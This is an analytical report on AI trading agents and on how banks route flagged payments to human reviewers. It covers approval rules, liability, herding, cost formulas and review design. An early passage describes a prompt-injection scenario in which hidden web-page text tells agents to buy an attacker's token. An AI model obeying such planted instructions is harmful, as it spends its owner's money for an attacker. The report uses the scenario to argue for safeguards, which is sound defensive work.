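Seven Democratic members of the US House of Representatives, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), explained their concerns in a letter to the SEC on 23 June. They wrote that the output of these models can be unpredictable and hard to audit, and that a model may not understand an investor's finances or tolerance for risk. They also raised prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent reads. They asked whether the SEC had required or recommended approval and limits on funding, positions and order size, but they did not demand that approval be mandatory.

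Prompt injection is probably the best argument for making approval mandatory. Suppose an attacker holds an obscure token and hides text in a web page telling any agent that reads it to buy the token, so that the attacker can sell when the price rises. Even if the injection works on the model, the attacker can't approve the trade. A user who reviews each trade can also catch a simple misunderstanding before it loses them money. Mandatory approval is feasible for some services, since Finder notes that Coinbase Advisor, a separate product registered with the SEC as an investment adviser, needs the user's approval before it takes any action.

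The platforms mostly want to leave the choice to the customer. When Coinbase launched its service, it compared it to handing over a gift card instead of a bank account, with limits the customer sets. The broker tastytrade lets customers either confirm each order or run a fully automated system, and holds them responsible in both cases. Customers benefit because an agent can act while they are asleep or at work, which is much of the reason to have one.

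Sarah Breeden (2026) also said in *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech on 30 June, that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was unlikely to be realistic. She was discussing payments as well as trading, and suggested that more sophisticated governance and accountability might be necessary.

Breeden is right about an agent that trades all day. The agent in the example places 288 orders a day, counting purchases and sales. Checking them at 20 seconds each would take 96 minutes, and the owner would soon stop reading them. But many owners want an agent that trades a few times a week, and for them approval takes about a minute a week. A rule that always required approval, or never did, would suit only one of these groups.

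The size of the order is a better guide to when to require approval. Suppose that checking an order costs the owner $1 in time and delay, that the owner notices half of all mistakes, and that a mistake costs 20% of the order's value. For a $500 purchase, each check saves an average of *p* × 0.5 × $100, where *p* is the chance that the order is a mistake, so approval is worthwhile if *p* is above 2%. For a $50 purchase, a mistake costs only $10, so *p* would have to be above 20%.

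A reasonable arrangement for the $5,000 account would be to apply the caps to everything and require the owner's approval for any purchase above $200, any option, and the first purchase of any asset. Raising a limit should also need approval. A request to buy should expire if the owner does not respond within, say, an hour. Small sales of existing holdings can go ahead automatically, because waiting for approval could make a loss worse.

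Approval also has to come from outside the agent. In Coinbase's own tests, Claude asked for confirmation in the chat before creating an order, while ChatGPT created it in one step, so the owner's protection depended on the AI app. Some cheaper models also picked the wrong product, such as one traded in dollars instead of in a digital currency tied to the dollar. A broker can avoid both problems by holding the order on its own servers until the owner confirms it.

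The confirmation screen should take its figures from the order rather than from the agent's description. Suppose the owner asks for $50 worth of a stock that trades at $40, and the agent orders 50 shares but describes the order as "50 of" the stock. The owner has a good chance of catching the mistake if the screen shows "$2,000, or 40% of this account", but is much less likely to catch it if the screen repeats the agent's wording. Even with accurate figures, approval is weak protection against a poorly chosen trade, because an owner who does not understand options can read every detail of an options order and still have no basis for refusing it.

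### Who pays for an agent's mistakes

Under the platforms' terms, customers bear their own investment losses. Webull's announcement says customers are solely responsible for checking order details before execution (TMCnet, 2026). Public limits its liability for most other damages to what the customer paid for the service in the previous twelve months, as far as the law allows. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers customers when a US brokerage fails, but it replaces missing assets, not money lost on a bad trade (Finder).

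Roberts reports that Robinhood does not consider hosting agents to be financial advice, and that it compares following an agent to asking the internet or a friend. The comparison is fairly good for a customer who connects an outside agent. It is weaker for the in-app version, where Robinhood selects the models and supplies the tools that let them trade with the customer's money, whereas a friend can usually only offer an opinion.

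These terms may be hard to apply in practice. Lawyers at the US firm Husch Blackwell note on LexBlog that it is unsettled whether an agent's trades count as investment advice and, if so, whether the adviser is the developer or the platform. Many rules against market manipulation raise another problem because they depend on intent. Spoofing, for example, means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it trades. If an agent places and cancels orders this way on its own, it may be unclear whether anyone had that intent.

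Who pays for losses also affects the limits. As with banks and fraud, a platform that bears none of the losses has little financial reason to refuse a bad order, and it may earn more if agents trade often. Making platforms pay for every loss would be worse, since customers could take wild risks, keep the gains and claim back the losses. It would be fairer for customers to bear the losses from trades that followed their instructions, and for platforms to bear the losses from trades that broke a cap or skipped an approval the customer had switched on. Robinhood says its support team can compare what a customer asked for with what the agent did, so it should often be possible to tell these cases apart.

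Regulators had given few specific answers by the summer. In their letter, Foster and Sherman asked the SEC to reply by 31 July, and Finder knew of no public reply when it published its comparison of the platforms. FINRA had already identified agents that act without human validation as a risk for brokers to manage, but it let brokers choose the safeguards. In Britain, Breeden said that existing rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind. The Bank and the FCA were discussing accountability with a group of outside experts, and the Treasury planned to consult on payments by AI agents.

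### What if thousands of agents sell at once?

Limits on one account cannot control what many accounts do together. If all 200,000 of Robinhood's agent accounts sold $500 of the same stock, the total would be $100 million. That equals a full day's trading in the made-up stock used earlier to set order limits (2 million shares at $50). Every order would pass a $500 cap, and many owners would probably approve theirs if the news was bad. Approval might still help a little, because owners would respond at different times.

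Foster and Sherman warned that agents with similar training might respond alike to market signals, which is usually called herding. Breeden raised the same concern but noted that professional firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. The $1.6 billion that Robinhood's agents have traded is tiny compared with the US market, so herding would mainly be a danger if agents became much more common or crowded into small stocks.

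Breeden asked whether markets need a new way to restrict or halt all trading if malfunctioning AI models set off a crash. Circuit breakers already do this when prices fall far enough. A halt that applied only to agents could start earlier and let other investors keep trading, but exchanges would need to know which orders came from agents, and ideally from which model.

Such a stop could also make a fall worse. It would remove the agents that were buying along with those that were selling, and owners whose agents were switched off might rush to sell by hand. As a narrower measure, each broker could track the combined orders of its customers' agents in each stock and have the ability to suspend one faulty model across all accounts. Owners should still be able to trade for themselves while the model is suspended.

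## Deciding which flagged payments go to a person

A bank has to ration its fraud analysts' time, just as an owner who approves only an AI agent's larger trades rations their own. The bank can let a flagged payment through, block it, or pay an analyst to examine it. Review is worth its cost only if the analyst is likely to make a better decision than the system would alone, and the bank may not have enough analysts to review every payment that meets this test.

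### Adding review to the pass-or-block threshold

The earlier threshold compared the cost of passing a payment, *pL*, with the cost of blocking it, (1 − *p*)*c*. Let *r* be the cost of the analyst's time, *a* the share of frauds the analyst misses, and *b* the share of honest payments the analyst wrongly blocks. A review then costs, on average,

*r* + *paL* + (1 − *p*)*bc*

and the system should choose the cheapest of the three actions. We keep *L* at £500 and *c* at £200, and suppose that a review costs £5 and that analysts miss 20% of frauds and wrongly block 5% of honest payments. The cost of a review is then £5 + £100*p* + £10(1 − *p*), or £15 + £90*p*.

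- Passing costs £500*p*, so review is cheaper when *p* is above 15/410, or about 3.7%.
- Blocking costs £200(1 − *p*), so review is cheaper when *p* is below 185/290, or about 64%.

The system should therefore pass payments with a fraud probability below 3.7%, block those above 64%, and send the rest to a person. The old threshold of 28.6% lies inside the review range. At that probability, passing and blocking each cost about £143 on average, while review costs about £41, so review saves the most money there.

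For a payment with an 80% chance of being fraudulent, review would cost £87 in this example and blocking only £40, because the analyst lets a fifth of the frauds through. More review also let more attacks through in a model of security alerts in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026). When analysts could review every alert instead of 12% of them, the false-alarm rate fell from 12.6% to 0.7%, but the detection rate also fell, from 97.1% to 88.5%. The model assumed that analysts recognise only 90% of real attacks.

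The review range depends heavily on the analysts and on what a delay does to the customer.

| Change to the example | Pass below | Block above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 64% |
| Analysts miss 40% of frauds | 4.8% | 47% |
| Analysts wrongly block 15% of honest payments | 8.1% | 61% |
| Both of these | 10.6% | 45% |
| A review costs £50 | 14.6% | 48% |
| The delay costs each honest customer £40 | 12.2% | 58% |

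Missed frauds mainly lower the upper limit, because many payments near it are fraudulent. Wrongful blocks and delays mainly raise the lower limit, because nearly every customer near it is honest. If a delay does as much harm as a block, as it might when a house purchase has to complete by noon, review is never better than blocking the payment.

There is also a price above which review is not worth buying for any payment. Where passing and blocking cost the same, they both cost *cL*/(*c* + *L*), and review beats them only if

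*r* < (1 − *a* − *b*) × *cL*/(*c* + *L*)

In the example, this limit is £107. For a small purchase where *L* is £20 and *c* is £10, the limit is £5, so a £5 review only breaks even. If an analyst decides by tossing a coin, *a* + *b* = 1 and the review has no value. These error rates are invented, and a bank would have to measure its own.

Blocking payments without review also requires the highest scores to be reliable. In Zeimarani and colleagues' simulation of Pix, automatic blocking with a good model stopped about 43 honest payments in 20 simulated days. The same rule blocked about 423,000 honest payments with their weakest model, because it gave so many of them the maximum score.

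Deng would let a bank automate an action only where recent checks of past cases show that the action's error rate is below a set limit. Everything else goes to an analyst. On one day in a public dataset of online purchases, this rule approved 2,777 of 3,267 purchases automatically and sent the other 490 to review. It blocked none automatically because the evidence did not support it. Checking a sample of the approved purchases took another 308 reviews, for a total of 798, or 24% of the day's purchases.

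### Which cases to review first

A review team that is big enough for the average workload can still be too small much of the time. In Deng's tests on a second dataset, of card payments, reviews averaged 46% of payments but exceeded 50% in about two fifths of the hours tested. When there are more cases than the team can review, someone or something has to choose which ones the analysts see.

Ranking cases by how much a review should save is better than putting the highest fraud scores first, as many queues do. The saving is the cost of the best automatic action minus the cost of a review. In this made-up queue, the analysts have the same error rates as before, but the payments differ in size.

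| Payment | Chance of fraud | *L* | *c* | Best automatic action | Cost of review | Saving from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | £60 | £20 | Block, £8 | £13 | −£5 |
| B | 40% | £200 | £50 | Block, £30 | £23 | £8 |
| C | 20% | £1,000 | £200 | Block, £160 | £53 | £107 |
| D | 8% | £5,000 | £400 | Block, £368 | £103 | £265 |
| E | 3% | £2,000 | £300 | Pass, £60 | £32 | £28 |

If the analysts have time for two cases, ranking by score sends them A and B and saves about £3, while ranking by saving sends them D and C and saves £372. Payment A has the highest score but is not worth reviewing, because the system can block it at little cost and will usually be right.

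Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022), in *A new perspective on classification*, proved that this order is best even when nobody knows how many cases the team will get through. Suppose the team reaches the first case on 90% of days and the second on 50%. With D first and C second, the expected saving is 0.9 × £265 + 0.5 × £107, or £292. With C first, it is £229. Putting a less valuable case ahead of a more valuable one always lowers the expected saving.

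They also trained models to put cases in this order directly, and tested them on 14 datasets, three of them about fraud. These models averaged 0.36 on a measure of expected profit. An ordinary classifier, trained to predict which cases would succeed, averaged 0.21, and one trained with the costs of errors averaged 0.29. However, the fraud tests counted only the cost of an investigation and the money lost to missed frauds, so a bank that copied them would leave out the harm to honest customers.

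The proof assumes every case takes the same time to review. If D takes 40 minutes because the analyst has to phone the customer, and C takes 10, then reviewing D saves £6.60 a minute and reviewing C saves £10.70, so C should go first. Deadlines matter too, since an analyst may not be able to finish a valuable case with two minutes left.

Ranking by money also puts small payments at the back of the queue, and some customers make only small payments. For someone with one account and little in it, a blocked £60 transfer could mean a week without food. If *c* covers only the bank's own costs, a human reviewer will probably never see that customer's flagged payments.

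### What happens to cases that nobody reaches

If nobody reviews a flagged payment in time, the system applies a default outcome. On Pix, an unreviewed transfer settles when its hold runs out, so a bank that flags more transfers than its analysts can review lets many of them through.

Zeimarani and colleagues compared two rules in a simulation. One used fixed thresholds, sending suspicious transfers to analysts and blocking the most suspicious automatically. The other blocked nothing automatically but raised its threshold for alerts as the queue grew. Without either rule, victims lost 79% of the money sent to fraudsters.

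| Analysts | Alerts that expired, fixed rule | Alerts that expired, queue-aware rule | Money lost, fixed rule | Money lost, queue-aware rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six, working when alerts arrive | 2% | 1% | 12% | 22% |
| The same hours, spread evenly over the day | 52% | 3% | 27% | 27% |
| Three, working when alerts arrive | 77% | 12% | 32% | 31% |

Changing the shifts cut the share of alerts that expired under the fixed rule from 52% to 2% without adding hours. Before hiring anyone or buying a new model, any bank with a review queue should compare its rota with the times its alerts arrive.

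With enough analysts, the fixed rule did better because its automatic blocks took no analyst time. With half as many analysts, the two rules lost about the same amount, but the queue-aware rule stopped 40% of the money before it left the victim's account, compared with 24% for the fixed rule. The fixed rule made up the difference by catching later transfers between the thieves' own accounts. It could do this because the simulation applied the rule at every bank, so a single bank could not rely on catching those transfers. For one bank with too few analysts, the queue-aware rule is probably the better choice.

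Understaffing also changes which errors the bank makes. Under the fixed rule with six analysts, the bank blocked about 404 honest payments in 20 days, and the analysts made 361 of those mistakes. With three analysts, the total fell to 127 because most flagged payments settled before anyone could review them. A manager who watched only complaints about blocked payments might think the service had improved.

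The simulation assumed that a case typically takes six minutes and that analysts miss 45% of scams, miss 15% of account takeovers (in which a thief gets control of the customer's account), and wrongly refuse 3% of honest payments. No public source gives real figures for these, so the direction of the results is more trustworthy than their size.

The pass-or-block threshold is a sensible way to set the default. In the example, the system should let an unreviewed payment through if its chance of fraud is below 28.6% and stop it if the chance is higher. On Pix, stopping it means refusing it before the hold expires. A frozen account needs more care because it usually stays frozen by default, and the harm to an honest customer grows each day the case waits.

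Before it ranks the queue, a bank should decide what happens by default to payments nobody reviews. If they all go through, reviewing payment B in the earlier table saves £58 instead of £8, because the alternative is to pass it at a cost of £80. B then moves ahead of E, and even A becomes worth reviewing.

When the queue is too long, the bank can also set *r* in the formula higher than the actual cost of a review. Setting it to £50 narrows the review range in the earlier example from 3.7–64% to 14.6–48%. The system then decides the clearest cases at once and leaves analysts the ones where they help most, which is better than letting cases expire based on when they arrived.

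### Learning who should decide

Human review helps most on payments where an analyst is much more likely than the model to be right. The simplest rule, which sends a person whatever the model is unsure of, can select other payments instead, because a case that is hard for the model may be just as hard for the analyst. Suppose a customer has fallen for a scam and insists that the payment is genuine, so the model would be right 50% of the time and an analyst 55%. On another payment, the model would be right 80% of the time and the analyst 97%, because a phone call will show whether the customer made it. The model is less sure about the scam, but review raises the chance of a correct decision by only 5 percentage points there, compared with 17 on the other payment.

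Learning to defer is meant to send the analyst the second payment. It trains the system on past human decisions as well as past outcomes, so that the system can estimate whether it or the analyst is more likely to be right. In the formula for the cost of review, *a* and *b* are then predictions for each case, and possibly each analyst, rather than averages.

Leitão and colleagues explain why early methods for deciding which cases to send to an analyst were hard to use for fraud. They needed a human decision on every training case, but analysts see only a small and unusual share of payments. They also ignored how many cases each analyst could handle, so they would send every case to one analyst if that person was better than everyone else. Some methods trained the model to specialise in the cases it kept, so it had little useful advice for analysts on the other cases and could not take over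 if they were away. Selective labels are another obstacle, because nobody knows whether an analyst was right to block a payment.

Researchers at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, and colleagues in Lisbon created *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) because no large public record of analysts' decisions existed. It contains the decisions of 50 simulated analysts on artificial bank account applications, which are based on real ones. The simulated analysts vary in skill. Some tend to agree with the model, some rely on only a few details, and some are more likely to wrongly reject older applicants.

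The researchers compared three ways of assigning cases in 300 test scenarios. The simplest refused the top-scoring 5% of applications, sent the next-highest to analysts at random until the analysts reached capacity, and accepted the rest. The other two predicted each analyst's mistakes and assigned cases accordingly. With the full mix of analysts, the simplest method cut the cost of errors by about 18% compared with the model alone, and the other two cut it by about 15%. A method that predicted mistakes did best only when the team consisted entirely of one of the three more predictable types of analyst. The researchers suggest that the training data contained too few frauds to learn from.

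The model alone wrongly refused older applicants about three times as often as younger ones. The elaborate methods did have one advantage, in that they narrowed this gap in some scenarios, while the simple method widened it slightly.

A later method, DeCCaF, did better. Alves and colleagues trained one model to estimate the chance of fraud and another to estimate the chance that each analyst would be right about each case. Training the second model takes only one analyst's decision per past case, which is all that most fraud teams have. A separate program then assigns a batch of cases at once, within each analyst's workload limit, so it can save the best analyst for cases that the others would probably get wrong.

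DeCCaF cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average in tests with teams of nine simulated analysts. In one typical scenario, errors on 100 alerts cost as much as 3.4 missed frauds with DeCCaF, compared with 3.6 with an earlier form of learning to defer, 4.0 with random assignment and 4.6 with the model alone. DeCCaF was clearly better in five of the six scenarios. In the sixth, where refusing an honest applicant cost the least, it did no better than random assignment, and its predictions of which analysts would be right were unreliable. The test gave the model and each analyst roughly equal numbers of alerts, so it could not show how many cases people should handle in total.

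Neither study involved real analysts. The FiFAR paper warns that its simulated analysts cannot replace real people and that a working system would need to learn from real decisions. Simulated analysts also make mistakes according to a formula, so their mistakes may be easier for a model to predict than those of real people. The 8.4% saving is enough to justify a trial but too uncertain to use in a budget.

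Newer work has made the theory more realistic. Zeimarani and colleagues cite a 2026 method, FALCON, that accounts for analysts' fatigue. Montreuil's *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* studies how an attacker could manipulate the choice of who decides, and how to defend against it. Such attacks are plausible in fraud detection because thieves can send small test payments to find out which kinds trigger a review.

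For most banks, ranking by expected saving is a better starting point, since it needs only estimates of costs and average error rates. The bank should record which analyst decided each case so that it can try learning to defer later. Alves and colleagues suggest also sending each analyst some randomly chosen cases. Otherwise, the best analyst gets the hardest cases and may look worse than the others.

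### AI models that triage alerts

Since 2025, more of the research has focused on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. These models can read a customer's records and write up a case, which might relieve an overloaded team. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) cites an industry estimate that false positives take up about 27% of the working hours of teams that fight financial crime. In the paper's design, an AI agent investigates the difficult cases, then a set policy either resolves each one automatically or sends it to a person.

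Other designs leave the decision to the analyst. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that recommends an outcome for money-laundering alerts, cites its evidence and indicates how uncertain the recommendation is. Investigators remain accountable for the result. An analyst can check a cited transaction in seconds, so such a system may save time even when its recommendation is wrong.

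An AI that closes alerts by itself is another reviewer with its own *r*, *a* and *b*. Suppose a team receives 1,000 alerts, of which 140 are frauds, and can review only 400. If it picks 400 at random and lets the rest through, it catches about 45 frauds and wrongly blocks 17 honest customers. If an AI first closes 600 alerts on honest customers, but also 7 on frauds, the team can review all 393 remaining alerts. It then catches 106 frauds and wrongly blocks 13 customers.

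Even an AI that wrongly closed half of the frauds would help this overloaded team, because the analysts would still catch 56. If the team had enough analysts to review all 1,000 alerts, the same AI would do harm. It would save about £9,000 in reviews and wrongful blocks, but the team would catch 56 fewer frauds, at a cost of £28,000. The value of AI triage therefore depends on how many frauds it closes and what would have happened to those alerts without it.

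Published tests often leave out the figures needed for this calculation. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) reviews a system that investigates credit card fraud in about seven steps. Its developers ran 500 investigations and measured how well it recovered evidence and whether its reasoning was consistent, but not how long a decision took, what it cost or whether its confidence was calibrated. Another study described its model's explanations as similar to an analyst's without reporting any comparison with analysts. A bank on a network with a 30-minute hold would first need to know how long each decision takes.

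Asking an AI to check its own work is not a reliable safeguard. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), which studied security alerts, found that when a model reviewed its conclusion within the same chain of reasoning, it spoiled more correct answers than it fixed wrong ones. The resulting system uses a separate component to challenge the conclusion and an ordinary program with no language model to fetch the evidence.

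A bank could begin by letting the AI gather evidence and suggest an order for the queue, while analysts still decide every case they reach. If the AI also records what it would have decided, the bank can compare its answers with the analysts' decisions and with frauds discovered later. The bank could then let the AI close the types of alert in which it has missed very few frauds.

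## Making human review a real check

An analyst improves on the system's decision mainly by finding information that wasn't in the model's inputs. An analyst who sees only a fraud score and has 20 seconds to decide will usually just sign off on the model's decision.

### What a reviewer needs

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes the screen that fraud analysts use at a large online retailer. It shows the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the buyer's device, the internet connection's location, and the history of the card or account. The analyst can approve the purchase, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague, who does more research or contacts the customer. Escalating is much more likely to produce the right answer, but it takes far longer.

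A bank's reviewer needs all of this, plus the receiving account's history. It also helps to know which rule or model raised the alert, and how many past payments with the same score were fraudulent, because a score of 80 out of 100 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance of fraud.

The analyst also needs the authority to overrule the model in either direction, with about the same effort each way. Suppose blocking a payment takes one click, while releasing it takes a written case and a manager's signature. An analyst with 40 alerts waiting will block payments they should have released, and the bank will have caused those errors by the way it set up its software.

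### One alert: £9,400 to a new payee

In this made-up case, a customer of twelve years sends £9,400 to a payee she added ten minutes earlier. Her largest payment in the past year was £900. The model estimates a 20% chance of fraud. The bank estimates from similar cases that this consists of a 5% chance of an account takeover and a 15% chance of a scam, in which the customer sends the money herself.

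| Evidence | Supports release | Supports a block |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Her usual phone and location | A new device, or a password reset that morning |
| Source of the money | Savings built up over months | A loan taken out an hour earlier |
| Receiving account | Years old, with ordinary activity | Opened last month, or already reported by other victims |
| How she got the account details | She checked them by phoning a number she already had | By email or text, especially if the details had "changed" |
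| Her manner on the phone | She explains the payment freely | Somebody has told her to hurry, or what to tell the bank |

The login came from her usual phone. The analyst calls her on a number the bank has held for years, because a thief could have added a newer one, and she confirms that she made the payment. This almost rules out a takeover. But a scam victim would give the same answer, so the chance of fraud is now 15/(15 + 80), or 16%, only slightly lower than before the call.

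Asking how she got the account details is much more useful. Suppose she is paying a builder who emailed yesterday to say that his bank details had changed. If 40% of scam victims and 2% of honest customers would tell such a story, the chance of fraud becomes

(15 × 0.40) / (15 × 0.40 + 80 × 0.02) = 79%

Suppose instead that she phoned the builder on the number from an old invoice, and he read her the details. If 1% of scam victims and 30% of honest customers do this, the chance that she is being scammed falls to 0.6%.

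With £9,400 at stake and £400 of harm from a wrongful block, the threshold from the earlier formula is about 4%. The analyst should therefore block the payment after the first story and release it after the second. If the customer gives no useful explanation, the analyst should keep asking. In Britain, the bank needs reasonable grounds for suspicion to delay the payment further, and the emailed change of details would probably provide them.

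The fraud score stays at 20% after the phone call because the call is not one of the model's inputs. An analyst who has to wait for the score to drop before releasing a payment cannot use what the customer said.

### What happened when fraud analysts saw the model's score

The most direct evidence comes from two experiments with the same three professional analysts, who reviewed past purchases from the same retailer. All the purchases had middling model scores, indicating uncertainty. The results conflict on whether seeing the score helps.

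In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had analysts review a sample of purchases, half of which were fraudulent. The analysts judged 200 purchases from the data alone and got about 62% right. On another 200, they also saw the model's score and got about 51% right, no better than guessing. With the score, they took 45 seconds per purchase instead of 60.

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the test under more realistic conditions. They used the actual fraud rate for such purchases, 15%, let the analysts escalate, and gave them 500 purchases in each condition. They also measured the revenue the retailer lost to mistakes, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned.

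| What the analysts saw | Average time | Frauds caught | Honest purchases refused | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 79 seconds | 49% | 19% | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51 seconds | 49% | 12% | 8.9% |
| Data, score and a genuine explanation (three methods) | 58–67 seconds | 38–41% | 8–12% | 9.7–11.6% |
| Data, score and a random explanation | 56 seconds | 39% | 10% | 9.0% |
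| Data, score and an irrelevant explanation | 62 seconds | 30% | 10% | 9.7% |

This time, accuracy rose from 77% to 82% when the analysts saw the score. They refused fewer honest customers but caught no more frauds. The change in lost revenue was too small to distinguish from chance.

Most of the time saved seems to have come from fewer escalations, which fell from 5.9% of purchases to 2.2%. The researchers counted each escalation as ten extra minutes, so this drop accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. The score mainly made analysts more willing to decide alone. That is good if the purchases didn't need a senior analyst, but the study can't show whether they did, because the researchers assumed that senior analysts were always right.

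Accuracy is a poor measure here. With 15% fraud, an analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time, more often than these professionals. But the researchers counted a missed fraud as a loss of three times the purchase price and a wrongful refusal as a loss of 0.8 times. On those figures, approving everything would lose about 13% of revenue if frauds and honest purchases are about the same size. The analysts were therefore worth having, even though they missed half the frauds.

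The explanations listed the six details that had most influenced the score, in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it. The explanations slowed the analysts down without improving their decisions. Explanations built from random details, or from irrelevant ones such as the seconds on the purchase's time stamp, worked about as well as genuine ones. The analysts still felt certain of more of their decisions with genuine explanations (27–36%) than with the score alone (24%).

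In the table, analysts with explanations also caught fewer frauds. The drop from 49% to 39% could be chance, because each condition contained only about 75 frauds and the difference is about eight. A bank should still check whether explanations make its analysts miss more fraud before adding them to its screens.

The different fraud rates explain only part of the disagreement between the experiments. If we reweight the first experiment's results to 15% fraud, accuracy still falls from 77% to 72% when the score is shown. Chance could plausibly explain the rest, since that result was only weakly significant (p = 0.08). Practice could too, because the analysts always worked without the score first. Analysts clearly work faster with the score, but its effect on their judgement remains unsettled because there were only three analysts and the experiments gave opposite results.

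*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* found that an AI agent investigating fraud cases could give a coherent reason for departing from the fraud model's score without its judgement being any better. The paper recommends studying trust in a system's answer separately from trust in its explanation. A reviewer who receives a well-written case summary should therefore check the transactions it cites before accepting its conclusion.

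### Following advice that is wrong

Researchers have studied over-reliance more often in other kinds of work. *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines over-reliance as the share of an AI's wrong answers that people accept, and under-reliance as the share of its right answers that they reject. The study gave people extra analysis written by a language model alongside an AI's recommendation. Neither accuracy nor reliance changed significantly, whether the analysis appeared step by step or all at once.

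*AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutors and people recruited online on decisions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestions made significantly more mistakes than those who didn't. Among participants shown only the AI's label, tutors were wrong in 66% of these cases despite their expertise, compared with 76% for the online group.

These rates make it hard for a person and a model to beat the model alone. Let *A* be the share of cases the model gets right, *o* the over-reliance and *u* the under-reliance. For a yes-or-no decision, the pair is right in

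*A*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *A*)(1 − *o*)

of cases. The pair beats the model only if the mistakes the person corrects, (1 − *A*)(1 − *o*), outnumber the right answers the person spoils, *Au*. If the model is right 85% of the time and the reviewer accepts two thirds of its mistakes, the reviewer corrects 5 cases in 100. The reviewer must then wrongly overrule fewer than 6% of the model's right answers, or the bank would do better without the review.

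Some evidence about people who work with models is more encouraging. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe an earlier study in which five anaesthetists looked for signs that surgical patients would run short of oxygen. They did better with a model and its explanations than with their own knowledge alone. This shows that a model can help an expert, but not whether the expert improved on the model. The two fraud experiments have the same limitation, because neither tested the model deciding on the purchases alone.

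*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that over-reliance on AI comes partly from misaligned incentives in the way organisations set up AI-assisted decisions, so careless reviewers may not be the only cause. For example, if a bank sets fraud analysts a target of 100 cases a day, they can meet it comfortably by agreeing with the score, but not if they phone customers. Unless the bank also measures wrong decisions, the target rewards analysts for agreeing.

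Too many alerts have a similar effect. Suppose five analysts have a total of 30 working hours each day. With 300 alerts, they can spend six minutes on each, which leaves time for some phone calls. With 1,800 alerts, they have one minute for each, so they stop making calls and rely on the same data the model used. The Citigroup trader who dismissed hundreds of warnings at once is an extreme case. The fraud experiments did not vary the workload, so they cannot show how heavy it must be before review stops helping. A bank can look for that threshold in its own records by comparing missed frauds and wrongful blocks on busy and quiet days.

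### Comparing four designs for review

A firm can have analysts record a provisional decision before they see the score and let them change it afterward. In the two fraud experiments, working without the score took 15 to 28 seconds longer per purchase. At 1,000 cases a day, an extra 28 seconds each adds almost eight hours of work, or one more analyst. Analysts without the score were more accurate in the first experiment but less accurate in the second.

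Laboratory studies commonly use a multi-step procedure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, counts 20 studies that did so and 4 that showed the AI's advice alongside the task. Results from the multi-step studies may therefore not carry over to a fraud team that sees the score immediately. A sensible compromise is to hide the score at first on a random tenth of cases, which would add about 47 minutes of work a day. The bank would then learn how often the score changes an analyst's mind, and whether the change is usually right.

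Requiring two analysts to agree before blocking a payment protects honest customers but lets more fraud through. Suppose 200 of 1,000 reviewed payments are fraudulent, and each analyst misses 20% of frauds and wrongly blocks 5% of honest payments. The first analyst proposes to block 160 frauds and 40 honest payments. A second, independent analyst would release 38 of those honest payments, but also 32 of the frauds.

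If each missed fraud costs £500 and each review £5, the second reviews cost £17,000 in all. They are worth it only if a wrongful block does more than about £450 of harm. Blocking most ordinary payments does less harm than that, but freezing an account can easily do that much. The second analyst should decide without seeing the first one's answer, since otherwise the easiest response is to agree. Some evidence suggests that second opinions would differ: on a very small set of shared purchases, Jesus and colleagues found that pairs of analysts agreed 77% of the time without the score and 63% with it.

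Writing a reason for each decision takes an analyst perhaps a minute, so 200 proposed blocks would take over three hours. The experiments above did not test whether writing reasons improves decisions. Reasons are more clearly useful as a record, because a manager, a regulator or the customer may later ask why the bank acted. Each reason should include at least one fact besides the score, such as "receiving account opened nine days ago". If an AI drafts the reason and the analyst only signs it, the record shows very little about what the analyst thought.

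**Planted test cases.** The bank adds old cases with known outcomes to the analyst's queue, without letting the analyst's decisions on them affect real customers. These should include legitimate payments that the model scored as high risk, to show whether the analyst is simply following the model. The main drawback is that this method is slow. At one planted fraud per working day, it takes ten weeks to get through 50, and if the analyst misses 10 of them, the true miss rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%.

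The two fraud experiments worked much like tests with planted cases, and showed that skilled analysts missed at least half of the frauds. Neither the analysts' speed nor their confidence would have revealed this. Test cases should be rare enough not to change what analysts expect to find. In the first experiment, the analysts treated nearly four fifths of purchases as legitimate even though half were fraudulent, probably because frauds are much less common in their usual work.

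A bank that can afford only one of these designs should probably choose planted cases, because they measure the errors directly and can show whether any of the other designs is worth paying for.

### When a reviewed decision still counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal effect on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), read this as a general prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

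That case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, which would not tell her how it weighed the details behind her score. SCHUFA argued that its clients made the actual decisions. But according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The CJEU held that where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise the customer might get no explanation, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the company that could would have no duty to.

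The judgment is about credit, but its reasoning could extend to a company that sells fraud scores to banks. If a bank's analysts confirm 99% of the blocks that a score recommends, the bank will struggle to show that the score isn't decisive. High agreement alone doesn't prove that it is, since the score might be very accurate. The bank would need evidence that its analysts examine the cases and sometimes reach a different answer.

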